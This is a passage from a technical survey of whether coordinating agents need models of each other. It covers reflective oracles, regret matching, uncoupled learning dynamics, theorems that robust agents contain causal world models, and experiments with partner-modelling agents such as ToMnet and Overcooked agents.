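Leike and colleagues respond with a class of policies large enough to contain its own best replies. They use a *reflective oracle*, a theoretical device that a program can query to find out whether any program, including itself, has more than a given probability of outputting 1. A program could create a paradox by querying the oracle about its own output and then doing the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering such queries at random. If it answers "1" half the time and "0" half the time, the program outputs each half the time, and neither answer is wrong. With such an oracle, an agent can reason about partners as powerful as itself, and its beliefs can cover every computable policy as well as the best replies to those beliefs.

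No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, though one can approximate it to any desired accuracy given enough time. Nobody can tell when the approximation has reached that accuracy. The construction therefore shows that mutual modelling is possible in principle, but it does not give designers a usable method.

Even a grain of truth is not enough if the agents must also learn what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing matching pennies, where the first wins if their choices match and the second wins if they differ. The first agent keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so they win two-thirds and one-third of the rounds. Either could win every round by changing its policy, but each starts out nearly certain that any change will bring zero reward forever, so neither tries. Their beliefs are accurate about everything they observe,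 so nothing corrects their mistake about the actions they never take.

The remedy is exploration. In *Thompson sampling*, an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that agents which do this over their class of environments converge to approximate equilibrium in any computable game, even one they do not know at the start. These agents still do not generally learn what the others would do in situations that never arise, so they can play well together with a poor causal model of each other.

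*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) corrects part of this account. It notes that the 2016 paper focused on unknown games and Thompson sampling, and did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem about Bayesian players. The 2025 paper gives that solution and more complete proofs of many of the other results.

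### Learning from regret

Other learners do not forecast at all. In 2000, Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, introduced *regret matching*. After each round, a player asks how much more it would have earned if it had replaced its latest action with another one every time it used it in the past. Let j be the latest action, k an alternative, t the number of rounds so far, and u(k, b) the player's payoff from k when the others choose b. The average gain from the replacement is

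D(j, k) = (1/t) Σ [u(k, b) − u(j, b)], summed over the rounds in which the player chose j.

If D(j, k) is positive, it is the player's regret, and the player switches to k with probability D(j, k)/μ. Otherwise, the player does not switch to k. The constant μ must be large enough that the player always has some chance of repeating its last action. Any μ greater than 2M(m − 1) is large enough, where M is the largest absolute value of any possible payoff and m is the number of actions.

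In the record from the corridor, A waited at all 100 meetings, while B went at 20 and waited at 80. We assume that B went at the last one. Going instead of waiting would have gained A 3 points at each of the 80 meetings where B waited and lost it 7 at each of the 20 where B went, so D(wait, go) = (80 × 3 − 20 × 7)/100 = 1. In this game M is 6 and m is 2, so μ must be more than 12. If μ is 12.5, A goes at the next meeting with probability 1/12.5 = 0.08 and waits with probability 0.92.

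B has no regret about going and will certainly go again. If A waits, its regret falls to 93/101 = 0.92, and its chance of going at the next meeting falls to 7.4 per cent. After 15 such meetings A's regret is gone, and the robots are in an equilibrium in which B always goes first. The chance that A waits at all 15 meetings is about 55 per cent.

If A goes at the next meeting, the robots crash. A's regret about going is then 7/101, so it returns to waiting with a probability of only 0.6 per cent. B's regret about going becomes positive only at the ninth crash. The robots are more likely than not to crash at least 15 times in a row.

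Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if all players use the procedure, then in the long run the frequencies of their *joint* actions approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability one. The theorem does not guarantee that the players settle on fixed policies, that the frequencies converge to a single point in the set, or that play reaches a Nash equilibrium.

The charging robots' endless failure is not a correlated equilibrium, because a robot that chooses A always finds the other at A and would do better at B. Regret matching breaks this pattern because it has inertia, meaning that each player sometimes repeats its last choice even when it has regrets. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that if players always switched when they had regrets, a badly matched pair in a coordination game could alternate between failures forever. With inertia, one player eventually switches while the other stays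 put.

The procedure cannot converge to the fair arrangement that the lamp produced in the corridor, in which each robot goes first half the time. Near that even split, neither robot has any regret, so both repeat their last action. If B went first last time, it keeps going first, and the split becomes less even. Regret matching has nothing like the lamp to make the robots take turns.

Regret matching uses the other players' past moves only to work out what the player's own alternatives would have earned. It assumes that those moves would have been the same whatever the player had done. This causal assumption is false if the others are learning, but the theorem still holds. The basic procedure requires everyone to use it or something similar, because an opponent who knows how it works can keep a player's regret positive. Hart and Mas-Colell give a more complicated version that drives a player's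 regret to zero whatever the others do.

*A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that players do not need to observe one another. Each player knows only its own available actions and the payoffs it has received, not its payoff table or the number of other players. It estimates what an alternative action would have earned from the rounds in which it chose that action. Any limit of the joint frequencies of the players' actions is a correlated equilibrium.

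Play can also approach the set of correlated equilibria when players model each other. Foster and Vohra (1997) showed this for players who each make *calibrated* forecasts of the others and choose their best reply to those forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Forecasting is therefore one of several methods sufficient for getting play to approach this set.

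### Players who ignore each other's payoffs

Another theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell, from 2003, seems to support using models of others. It concerns *uncoupled* learning, in which a player's rule may not depend on other players' payoffs. They proved that no uncoupled rule of a certain kind leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game.

*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) sets out the conditions. Players adjust their strategies continuously, by smooth rules that depend only on their own payoffs and everyone's current strategies. Each game in the family has a single Nash equilibrium, which players must approach from every starting point. The equilibrium must also be stable, meaning that small deviations die out at a steady rate.

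The proof uses games with three players, each of whom has a payoff parameter that the others do not know. Player 1's equilibrium strategy depends only on player 3's parameter. If that parameter changes, player 1 must settle on a different strategy, although its own payoffs and the others' equilibrium strategies stay the same. Player 1's rule must therefore leave its strategy unchanged across a whole range of strategies, so it does not correct a small deviation by player 1. The same is true of players 2 and 3. The players together therefore lack the self-correction that the required kind of stability needs.

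The theorem does not prove that agents need models of each other, because it does not compare agents that have models with agents that lack them. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) defines an uncoupled player as one that can use its own payoffs and the full history of play. Fictitious play fits this definition, because a player using it counts the other's moves without considering why the other made them. Uncoupled players do not know what the others want, and that knowledge is closer to a theory of mind than to a forecast.

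The theorem also depends on its technical conditions. Researchers later found that uncoupled players could reach the equilibrium of one of Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexamples by keeping extra internal variables, such as a running estimate of where play is heading. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that a suitable rule of this type can stabilise any given equilibrium in which players randomise, but that every such rule is unstable in some other game, so the rule has to be chosen to fit the game.

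*Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes two four-player games that have the same payoff matrices and the same equilibrium, and differ only in which players affect which others. A learning rule that anticipates changes in payoffs can reach the equilibrium in one game but not in the other. A player cannot tell which game it is in from its own payoff matrix alone. A model of who affects whom, which is a causal fact about the group rather than about anyone's goals, would distinguish the games. However, the example concerns exact convergence to a mixed equilibrium, and agents often coordinate well without that.

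### Trial and error

Players can ignore each other's payoffs completely if the goal is to be close to equilibrium most of the time, rather than to converge and stay there. Foster and Young (2006) showed this with a rule called *regret testing*, in which a player uses only its own payoffs and need not know that anyone else exists. The player keeps to one strategy for a long stretch, trying its other actions now and then. If another action has earned noticeably more, the player picks a new strategy at random. Otherwise it usually keeps the old one. With suitable settings, two players who follow this rule are near a Nash equilibrium in the great majority of rounds.

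Young (2009) described a simpler rule for games with an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. A contented player repeats its action but occasionally experiments, keeping any change that pays better. If its payoff falls and stays down while its own action is unchanged, it becomes discontented and tries actions at random, and is more likely to settle on one that pays well. If the players' actions affect one another in a suitably general way, the players spend most of their time at an equilibrium of this kind. Pradelski and Young (2012) modified the rule so that, when there are several such equilibria, the players mostly end up at one with the highest total payoff.

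These results do not contradict the 2003 theorem, because the rules use memory and chance, and players occasionally leave the equilibrium. *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (2014) shows that deterministic uncoupled rules that depend only on the current actions fail even in some games where nobody has to randomise at the equilibrium.

Players' ignorance of each other does not explain every failure to converge, because some obstacles remain even when everyone's payoffs are known. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), by Milionis and colleagues, describes games in which no dynamics of a very general kind converge to the Nash equilibria, or even to approximate ones. Convergence here requires the long-run behaviour of the dynamics to coincide with the whole set of equilibria, so every equilibrium must be a resting place and there can be no others. Players who knew all the payoffs could still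 compute one equilibrium together and go straight to it, since the theorem does not forbid ignoring the rest.

### Speed, payoffs and new partners

Play can therefore settle without agents modeling each other, unless settling means smooth convergence to an exact Nash equilibrium in every game. Uncoupled players cannot achieve that, and in some games better-informed players cannot either. None of these theorems requires agents to have a *causal* model of each other.

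Even if models of others are not strictly necessary, trial and error may take impractically long to succeed. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that in some games with two actions per player, the number of rounds uncoupled players need to get near a Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of players. They have to reveal the relevant facts about their payoffs through their moves, and there may be very many of these facts. Players who already knew each other's payoffs would not have to reveal them, but might still find the equilibrium hard to compute.

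Correlated equilibrium is much easier to reach. In Hart and Mas-Colell's more complicated version of regret matching, a player's expected regret after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, regardless of the number of other players. Cutting regret to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many rounds. This is slow for robots that crash while they learn, but the number of rounds needed does not grow exponentially with the size of the group.

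A player without regret can still earn a poor payoff, because having no regret means only that it has done about as well as it could have by sticking to any one action against the same moves. For example, the corridor robots that each go with probability 0.3 have no regret but earn far less than they would by obeying the lamp. The row player in Fudenberg and Kreps's game could also have no regret while earning 2, although she would earn 3 if she understood how her partner learned. Under Pradelski and Young's rule, agents can sometimes find the best equilibrium without any model, but their theorem puts no useful limit on how long this takes.

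The theorems are least useful for new partners, because they assume that the same players stay in the game throughout. Suppose that robots A and D, which had each learned to go first with an old partner, each did so in 100 meetings before they met. Under regret matching, each of those meetings counts 3 points against waiting, and each crash counts 7 points in favour of it. Each robot therefore starts with 300 points against waiting, and neither has any chance of giving way until they have crashed 43 times, which adds 301 points in favour.

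Fictitious play does no better. If the robots ignore starting weights, each keeps going until the other has gone in more than 30 per cent of the meetings it has recorded, which also takes 43 crashes. Because their records are identical, both then wait at the same moment, and they continue to make the same choice as each other. The robots with a model of others and the robots without one both fail because they average over everything they have seen and do not detect that their partner has changed.

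## Theorems that capable agents must contain a model of their environment

Other theorems concern agents that cope with change better than robots A and D did. These theorems show that a single agent that performs well under a wide enough range of conditions must have learned how its environment works. If the environment includes a partner, the agent may have to learn something about the partner too.

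According to *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby shows only that some optimal controller always responds to the same state in the same way. A controller that does the same thing in every state would fit that description, so the theorem does not prove that any good controller of a system must have a model of that system, though people often cite it for that claim. Richens and Everitt set out to prove a more substantive version of the theorem.

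### Good decisions under interventions

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision. Its environment is a set of variables connected by cause and effect, and its payoff depends on the decision and on some of these variables. Someone then intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing a variable at one value or swapping its values. An intervention can also be a mixture, in which one of several changes is chosen at random with set probabilities. The agent knows what the intervention is, including these probabilities, but cannot practise in the changed environment. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment, and who cannot experiment on them to find out what the treatment has changed. The agent's *regret* is how far its average payoff falls below that of the best policy for the changed environment.

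They prove three theorems:

- *Theorem 1.* If an agent chooses the best policy under every such intervention and mixture, its choices determine the full causal model of everything that affects its payoff, including which variables cause which and with what probabilities.
- *Theorem 2.* If the agent's regret is never more than δ, its choices determine an approximate causal model. The errors grow in proportion to δ while δ is small, and the model may omit weak causal links.
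- *Theorem 3.* Conversely, a causal model is enough to work out the best policy for any intervention, and for any payoff that depends on the same variables. A slightly inaccurate model leads to a small regret.

The first two theorems assume that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent would have nothing to learn. They also hold only for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely balanced cases, such as when a variable affects how much the payoff fluctuates but not its average.

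### Reading the carrier's behaviour off the loader's choices

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its choice. In the example of the loader with the broken radio, the carrier obeys the dispatcher's message on 90 per cent of mornings. If the loader doesn't have the option of sweeping the floor, an observer who knows the payoffs (1 for a meeting, 0 otherwise) can work out the 90 per cent figure by watching the loader.

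One intervention is to forge a message that sends the carrier north, in which case a good loader goes north as well. Another is to close the north dock to the carrier, so that a good loader goes south. Now mix the two, forging the message with probability q and closing the dock with probability 1 − q. The loader knows q but not which of the two has happened. If the carrier obeys a message to go north with probability p, it will be at the north dock with probability qp. The loader should therefore go north if qp is more than ½ and south if it is less. As q rises from 0 to 1, the best choice flips once, where

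qp = ½, so p = 1/(2q).

If the loader switches at q = 5/9, p is 0.9. Forging messages to go south gives the other half of the carrier's response in the same way. Richens and Everitt build the whole model like this, one probability at a time, starting with the variables that affect the payoff directly and working back to their causes.

A loader that makes small mistakes may switch slightly too early or too late. If its regret is at most 0.01, it switches between q = 0.55 and q = 0.561, and the observer's estimate of p is between 0.89 and 0.91. If its regret is at most 0.1, the estimate could be from 0.82 to 1.

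The recovered number describes cause and effect rather than correlation. A second carrier might pick its dock by tossing a coin and then report its choice by radio, with a 10 per cent chance that the radio garbles the report. A log of messages and docks would look the same for both carriers, because message and dock match on 90 per cent of mornings. But a forged message has no effect on the second carrier, which still goes north half the time. At q = 0.8, the loader should go north with the first carrier (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) and south with the second (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). A loader that chooses well whatever anyone does to the messages has therefore learned how its carrier responds to them.

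The agent could not have learned this from the log alone. Richens and Everitt conclude that training an agent to cope with such changes includes a hidden causal discovery problem. If the training data are compatible with both carriers, no training method can guarantee good decisions.

### When the partner reacts

The theorems also assume that the agent's decision does not affect any part of the environment that affects its payoff. The carrier satisfies this assumption because it ignores the loader. Robot B in the corridor violates it if B watches A and reacts. Richens and Everitt expected that others could remove the assumption, since it mainly simplifies the proofs. But a partner that reacts creates a difficulty, as the corridor can illustrate.

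Suppose that an attentive B goes in 10 per cent of cases when it sees A going, and always goes when it sees A waiting. An inattentive B ignores A and goes in 19 per cent of cases. With the payoffs used earlier, A earns on average:

| | Attentive B | Inattentive B |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 3 − 9 × 0.10 = 2.10 | 3 − 9 × 0.19 = 1.29 |
| A waits | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Advantage of going | 1.10 | 1.10 |

A's best choice depends only on the last row, which is the same in both versions. Interventions on B's movements do not distinguish the versions either. If someone rewires B to do the opposite of what it would have done, A scores 5.1 points less by going than by waiting in both versions. If someone forces B to go or to wait, the two versions behave identically. So A could choose perfectly under all these interventions and their mixtures without learning whether B reacts to it.

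This changes if someone can also tamper with what B sees. Suppose B's camera shows A waiting, whatever A does. The attentive B then always goes, so A should wait. The inattentive B still usually waits, so A should go. If A also copes with this kind of tampering, it must have learned how B responds.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that robust agents must have learned a causal model even when their actions affect the environment. They consider the original assumption, that actions have no such effect, too strong because most real tasks violate it. A self-driving car, for instance, affects the traffic around it. In a workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, they presented an algorithm that recovers the model from the agent's choices. Their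 worked example has the same payoffs as the two docks, with a flip at q = 5/7 that gives a probability of 0.7.

However, the algorithm must be given some causal knowledge, namely how the variables that the decision directly affects respond to it. If B's movement is one of these variables, B's reaction to A is part of what the algorithm is given, not something it recovers. If the causal diagram instead places B's camera between A's move and B's, the algorithm only has to be given that the camera normally shows what A does. It can then recover how B reacts to the picture, provided that A's policy is also optimal when the picture is false.

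Ceriscioli and Mohan also come closest to a theorem for several agents. In a workshop paper, they identify conditions under which an observer can recover the full causal model from one robust agent, and then use it to derive optimal policies for the other agents in the same environment. They do this by converting a diagram with several decisions into one with a single decision. The result does not show that each member of a group must have a model of the others to coordinate with them.

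The theorems also apply less naturally when the partner is an agent than when its responses are fixed, because they assume that an intervention on one variable leaves the other causal mechanisms unchanged. But Richens and Everitt define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if they knew that its consequences had changed. A carrier that discovered that 80 per cent of its messages were forgeries might stop obeying them, just as the firm in the job market stops hiring graduates once everyone has to study. The 90 per cent figure would then no longer describe the carrier's behaviour.

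### Agents that pursue long goals

A second line of work varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can see the complete state of its environment and is instructed to bring about a sequence of events, or any one of several sequences. The *depth* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.

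Suppose that for every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof again uses the point at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose B has a fixed policy and gives way in 90 per cent of meetings when A goes. A must choose between two goals: going through the corridor 100 times with B giving way at most k times, or with B giving way more than k times. A's first action commits it to one of them. A capable agent chooses the likelier outcome, so its choice switches when k is around 90, which reveals how often B gives way. This procedure measures the left-hand side of the earlier corridor equation, which combines B's policy with the physics of the warehouse. An observer who knows the physics can then work out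 the policy.

If A can handle goals of depth 101 with δ = 0.1, the error for a probability of 0.9 is at most 0.045, compared with 0.14 at depth 11. The bound is less useful for rare events. If B barges through once in a hundred meetings, the error at depth 101 can be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability of 0.01. The bound is therefore consistent with A behaving as if B never barged through.

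It also implies nothing about agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even when an agent is optimal for every goal it must reach in its next step, its choices place no useful limits on the transition probabilities. An agent can pick the action more likely to succeed without knowing either action's probability of success. The 2024 theorems get exact probabilities from single decisions, but only because the known weights in each mixture provide a reference for measuring them.

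Real agents are unlikely to meet the condition for every goal. Richens and colleagues tested trained agents that did not, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals but did well on average. The transition probabilities recovered from them were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

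*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and cannot see the whole state. For random agents, the proof requires δ to be below ½, because an agent that tossed a fair coin between the two goals would do at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. Cifuentes also shows that an observer can recover the probabilities from a deterministic agent that handles only goals with two alternatives.

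Cifuentes explains that the extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. The goals refer to the true state, which the agent may not be able to see, so it can achieve a goal without realising it. Moving at random is also an optimal way to pursue these goals, because the agent gains nothing by being fast. Its only informed choice is the first one, when it commits to the likelier outcome. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that could not tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false. The result would cover a robot that bets well on B's hidden battery level, but not one that merely gets through the corridor without crashing.

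### Prediction, causation and partners that learn

The model in the 2025 theorem predicts the next state from the current state and the agent's action. It contains causal knowledge about the agent's own actions, because acting is a form of intervening, but it need not include how other variables affect one another within a single step. If the message and the carrier's choice of dock occur in the same step, the two carriers described above can have identical transition probabilities. The loader could then achieve every goal optimally without knowing whether messages direct the carrier or report its choice, but it would need to know this once someone started forging messages. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

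An agent may be able to coordinate well if it knows only the effects of its own actions. Suppose agent A's partner, B, plays tit-for-tat, and the state includes a record of A's last move. B's policy is then fixed, and the theorem applies. If A can handle long goals in this environment, its policy must contain the information that B copies A's moves. This amounts to a causal model of how B reacts, which A could have acquired without anyone supplying it.

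The theorem does not apply if B is still learning, because there is then no fixed probability for A to learn or for an observer to recover. Cifuentes also assumes fixed probabilities.

One could try to make the theorem apply by including B's memory in the state, since B may keep the same learning rule even as its behaviour changes. The 2025 version would then require that A can see that memory and that every earlier state can be reached again. Many learning rules make that return impossible. For example, a robot that uses regret matching divides by the number of meetings so far, which only goes up. Richens and Everitt's theorems do not solve the problem either, because they concern how well an agent decides after a known change, whereas a learning partner changes in ways that depend on everything the two have done.

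### What it means to contain a model

In these theorems, an agent "contains" a model if someone can reconstruct the model from its behaviour. Richens and Everitt call the policy *informationally equivalent* to a causal model, meaning that one can use the policy to answer any question one could answer with the model. Even if the loader were a lookup table with an entry for each value of q, an observer could still find the flip at 5/9. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses its model, for example to plan. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that "world model" is still an ambiguous term and that people can regard even a policy as implicitly containing one.

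The theorems therefore concern implicit models, whereas Lippi and colleagues proposed giving agents explicit ones. Designers do not have to build in a model that robust agents learn anyway, and researchers may not need a built-in model to understand such agents either. Richens and Everitt suggest extracting an interpretable causal model from any sufficiently robust controller, but their method would be laborious because it requires knowing the payoffs and observing the agent's choices under a huge number of interventions. Researchers could also look for the information inside a trained network, but that approach has its own problems.

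Richens and colleagues argue that since a general agent has to learn a model anyway, avoiding that work is no longer a good reason to design agents without an explicit one. An explicit model may also reduce the data an agent needs and make its behaviour easier to check. Experiments can test for these benefits.

The theorems do not apply to agents that coordinate only in familiar conditions. A robot that goes on green and waits on red coordinates perfectly while the lamp works and the other robots obey it, even though its policy contains almost no information about them. An agent needs only a little more information to be robust to a few changes. If the loader has to choose well only at q = 0.8, its policy need only reflect that the carrier obeys more than 62.5 per cent of the time. Richens and Everitt likewise expect agents that withstand fewer kinds of change to have learned less complete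 causal models.

The range of changes an agent must handle also affects whether it needs a model of individuals or of society. A warehouse robot that has to cope with closures elsewhere may need to learn how they affect the queue at its corridor. It would need to know how particular robots contribute to the queue only if it also had to perform well after someone interfered with those robots.

The theorems also don't apply to agents that can learn after a change. Richens and Everitt require good decisions immediately after the change, without retraining. If trials are as easy to run as they were for the loader with the broken radio, and the partner stays the same for long enough, an agent can recover from a change it had no model to predict.

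## Experiments that give agents a predictive model of their partners

An agent that can learn after a change may still learn too slowly. Robots A and D crashed 43 times before they adjusted to each other, and a model that could identify a new partner from its first few moves might have prevented most of those crashes. Researchers have built many such models and compared agents with and without them. If "need" means that agents do worse without a model, these comparisons test the 2021 conjecture more directly than the theorems do. Nearly all of the comparisons, however, concern models of individuals rather than of society.

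### How agents model a partner

In their survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2018), Stefano Albrecht and Peter Stone sort modelling methods by what the agent tries to infer. Some methods reconstruct the partner's policy from its moves. Fictitious play, for example, counts how often the partner has chosen each action. Other methods select from a list of predefined types, assign the partner to a class, infer its plan, or reason about its reasoning. The survey also covers graphical models, such as influence diagrams, and models of whole groups.

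Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, reviews more recent work and finds several disconnected lines of research, most of them committed to one technique from the start. He argues that a theory of mind should explain others' behaviour as well as predict it. By that standard, most of the models tested in coordination experiments are incomplete.

**Choosing from a list of types.** Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a signalling game that suits this method well. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob gains 1 point for guessing the number and loses 1 for a wrong guess, or he can pass and get 0. He then learns the number, and they play again, for 16 rounds in all. Pairs that train together invent private codes. Suppose Bob knows of two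 codes and considers them equally likely:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code X** | A | B | C | D |
| **Code Y** | A | C | B | D |

Suppose also that Alice follows her code 90 per cent of the time and otherwise sends one of the other three letters at random, so that each wrong letter has a probability of 1/30. In the first round she sends B, and the number turns out to be 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she uses code X is now

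(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1/30) = 0.964.

In the next round she sends C. Without the update, Bob would have given 3 a probability of 0.47, and passing would have been better than guessing. With it, the probability is 0.87, and guessing 3 earns 0.74 points on average. If the first number had been 1, he would have learned nothing, because both codes use A for 1.

Whether such a model is causal depends on what the types contain. The codes specify what Alice would send if someone changed the number she saw, but not how she would react to Bob's guesses. A type such as tit-for-tat does specify the partner's reactions. If the true type is missing from the list, Bob may become very confident in a wrong one.

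A neural network can instead learn to predict a partner's next action from what has happened so far. After each step, the training algorithm compares the prediction with what the partner did and adjusts the network to make that action more probable in similar situations. The resulting predictive model may also capture how the partner reacts to the agent, if the agent has tried enough different moves. A network trained only on old records can fail to distinguish a partner that obeys the lamp from one that gives way to the agent.

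The best-known network of this kind is ToMnet, from *Machine Theory of Mind* by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018). It has three parts. The first summarises an agent's earlier behaviour as a description of its character, and the second summarises the current episode as a description of its present state of mind. The third combines both descriptions with the current scene to predict the agent's next move and which object it will go for. In a test adapted from one that psychologists use with children, the researchers moved objects while the agent could not see them, and ToMnet predicted that the agent would go to where its preferred object had been.

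ToMnet learned to allow for other agents' false beliefs without anyone programming the concept into it. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured how well it predicted the agents it observed, but did not test whether an agent using it would coordinate better.

**Reasoning about the partner's reasoning.** An agent can also predict its partner by working out what the partner would want to do, given what the partner believes. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, describe one version. In active inference, agents choose actions that they expect to bring about preferred observations and reduce uncertainty. The agent keeps its own beliefs separate from what it takes its partner's beliefs to be, and plans each time step as follows:

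1. It estimates how likely the partner is to choose each action, given the partner's supposed beliefs and goals.
2. For each of those actions, it updates its own picture of the world and evaluates its own options.
3. It works out what it would observe after each pair of actions.
4. It works out what the partner would observe and then believe.
5. It weights the results by their probabilities and chooses an action.

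To plan further ahead, the agent repeats the first four steps from the end of every branch. The method is causal in form because it can predict how the partner would respond to a move the agent has never made. Its predictions are reliable only if its assumptions about the partner's goals and beliefs are right.

Planning for a partner's actions as well as one's own also takes much more computation. In the experiments, each agent has nine actions, so there are 81 pairs of actions per time step and up to 531,441 sequences of pairs over three steps, compared with 729 sequences for an agent that plans only its own moves. Pitliya and colleagues reduce the work by dropping unlikely branches. Deeper nesting increases the number of models needed. In a group of ten robots, each has nine others to model, and each of those has nine others in turn. Three levels of "what it thinks that I think" require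 729 models, and five levels require 59,049.

### Tracking a partner's moves

Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier compared learners with and without a predictive model of their partner in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). Independent learners estimated the payoff of each of their own actions. "Joint-action learners" estimated the payoff of each combination of actions and predicted the partner's choice by counting its past moves, as in fictitious play. Both kinds learned to coordinate in simple games. The joint-action learners were somewhat faster, but the extra information made little difference overall.

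One of their games shows why. Both players receive the same payoff:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Early in training, both players choose more or less at random. Row 3 then yields 1.7 on average, while rows 1 and 2 yield about −6. Column 3 also has the highest average of the columns, so the players move towards row 3 and column 3. From there, the row player does better by switching to row 2, and the column player then does better by switching to column 2. They settle there, with a payoff of 7. To reach 11, both would have to switch at once, because a player who switches alone brings the payoff down to −30.

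Accurate counts of the partner's actions do not help the players reach the best outcome, because the partner rarely plays its part in it, which gives each player a reason to avoid it too. Claus and Boutilier made the best outcome more likely by having learners explore optimistically, with extra weight on what an action would earn if the partner chose the best matching action. These agents therefore coordinated better when they did not rely only on an accurate forecast.

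### A shared apple patch and a three-by-three grid

A learner can also predict its partner as part of a model of its whole environment. In *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo, 2023), two self-interested agents share a simulated field with one patch of apples. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and stop growing back once the agents have eaten them all. Each agent can also fire a beam that temporarily removes the other.

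Some agents used DreamerV2, which learns a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. It then trains its policy on sequences generated by that model. Others used PPO or R2D2, which learn policies without a world model. After 2,000 episodes, the agents with world models ate more apples per head and had learned to leave the last apple until more grew back. The other agents kept exhausting the patch.

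The experiment shows a benefit from modelling the environment and the partner together, but cannot separate their effects. DreamerV2 has no component that models only the partner. Like the independent learner in the corridor, it predicts the combined effect of the partner's behaviour and the physics of the environment. The agents may have learned restraint just from predicting how apples grow, and Ríos and colleagues did not test a version that could predict the apples but not the partner. They also ran each algorithm with its standard settings rather than matching them for size and memory. The predictions did not serve only cooperation, since some imagined sequences showed the agent attacking its partner.

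*ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop papers (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), includes a paper that proposes a world model with separate parts for the surroundings and the teammate. This design would allow the missing comparison, but the paper reports no experiment.

Pitliya and colleagues gave their agents a separate model of the partner (theory of mind). In one task, two agents start at opposite corners of a three-by-three grid and have to change places. If they enter the same square, they are stuck for good. Without theory of mind, both take the shortest path and collide in the centre. When one of them has theory of mind, it expects the other to cross the centre and takes a path around it, so both arrive. In the second task, both agents know where one apple is and start equally far from it. Ordinary agents both go for that apple, and one gets nothing. An agent with theory of mind searches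 elsewhere and finds another apple.

In the first task, both kinds of agent planned three steps ahead, which makes the comparison fairer than many. But the ordinary agent assumed that its partner moved at random, so that from a corner the partner was equally likely to stay put or make any of the three possible moves. The experiment therefore compares a good model of the partner with a very poor one. Simply predicting that the partner would head straight for its goal would have been enough to avoid the collision, as would a rule that one agent always goes around the centre. Only one agent in each test had theory of mind. Two such agents might have run into the same problem as at the charging points, with each leaving the centre free for the other or both leaving the known apple alone.

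### Human models and varied partners in Overcooked

Many studies of coordination with new partners use a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks in a small kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. They have to share tools and stay out of each other's way. Agents usually learn by *self-play*, training with copies of themselves or a fixed partner.

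Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced the test in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They recorded pairs of people playing, trained a network to imitate them, and then trained an agent with that imitation as its partner. They tested the agent with a second imitation, trained on separate recordings. Self-play agents did very well with themselves but much worse with this stand-in for a human, and the agent trained with the human model did better. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. Carroll and colleagues also tried a planning program, which benefited from a human model only when that model exactly matched its partner.

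So a model of others helped during training, but the finished agent had no separate model of people that anyone could query.

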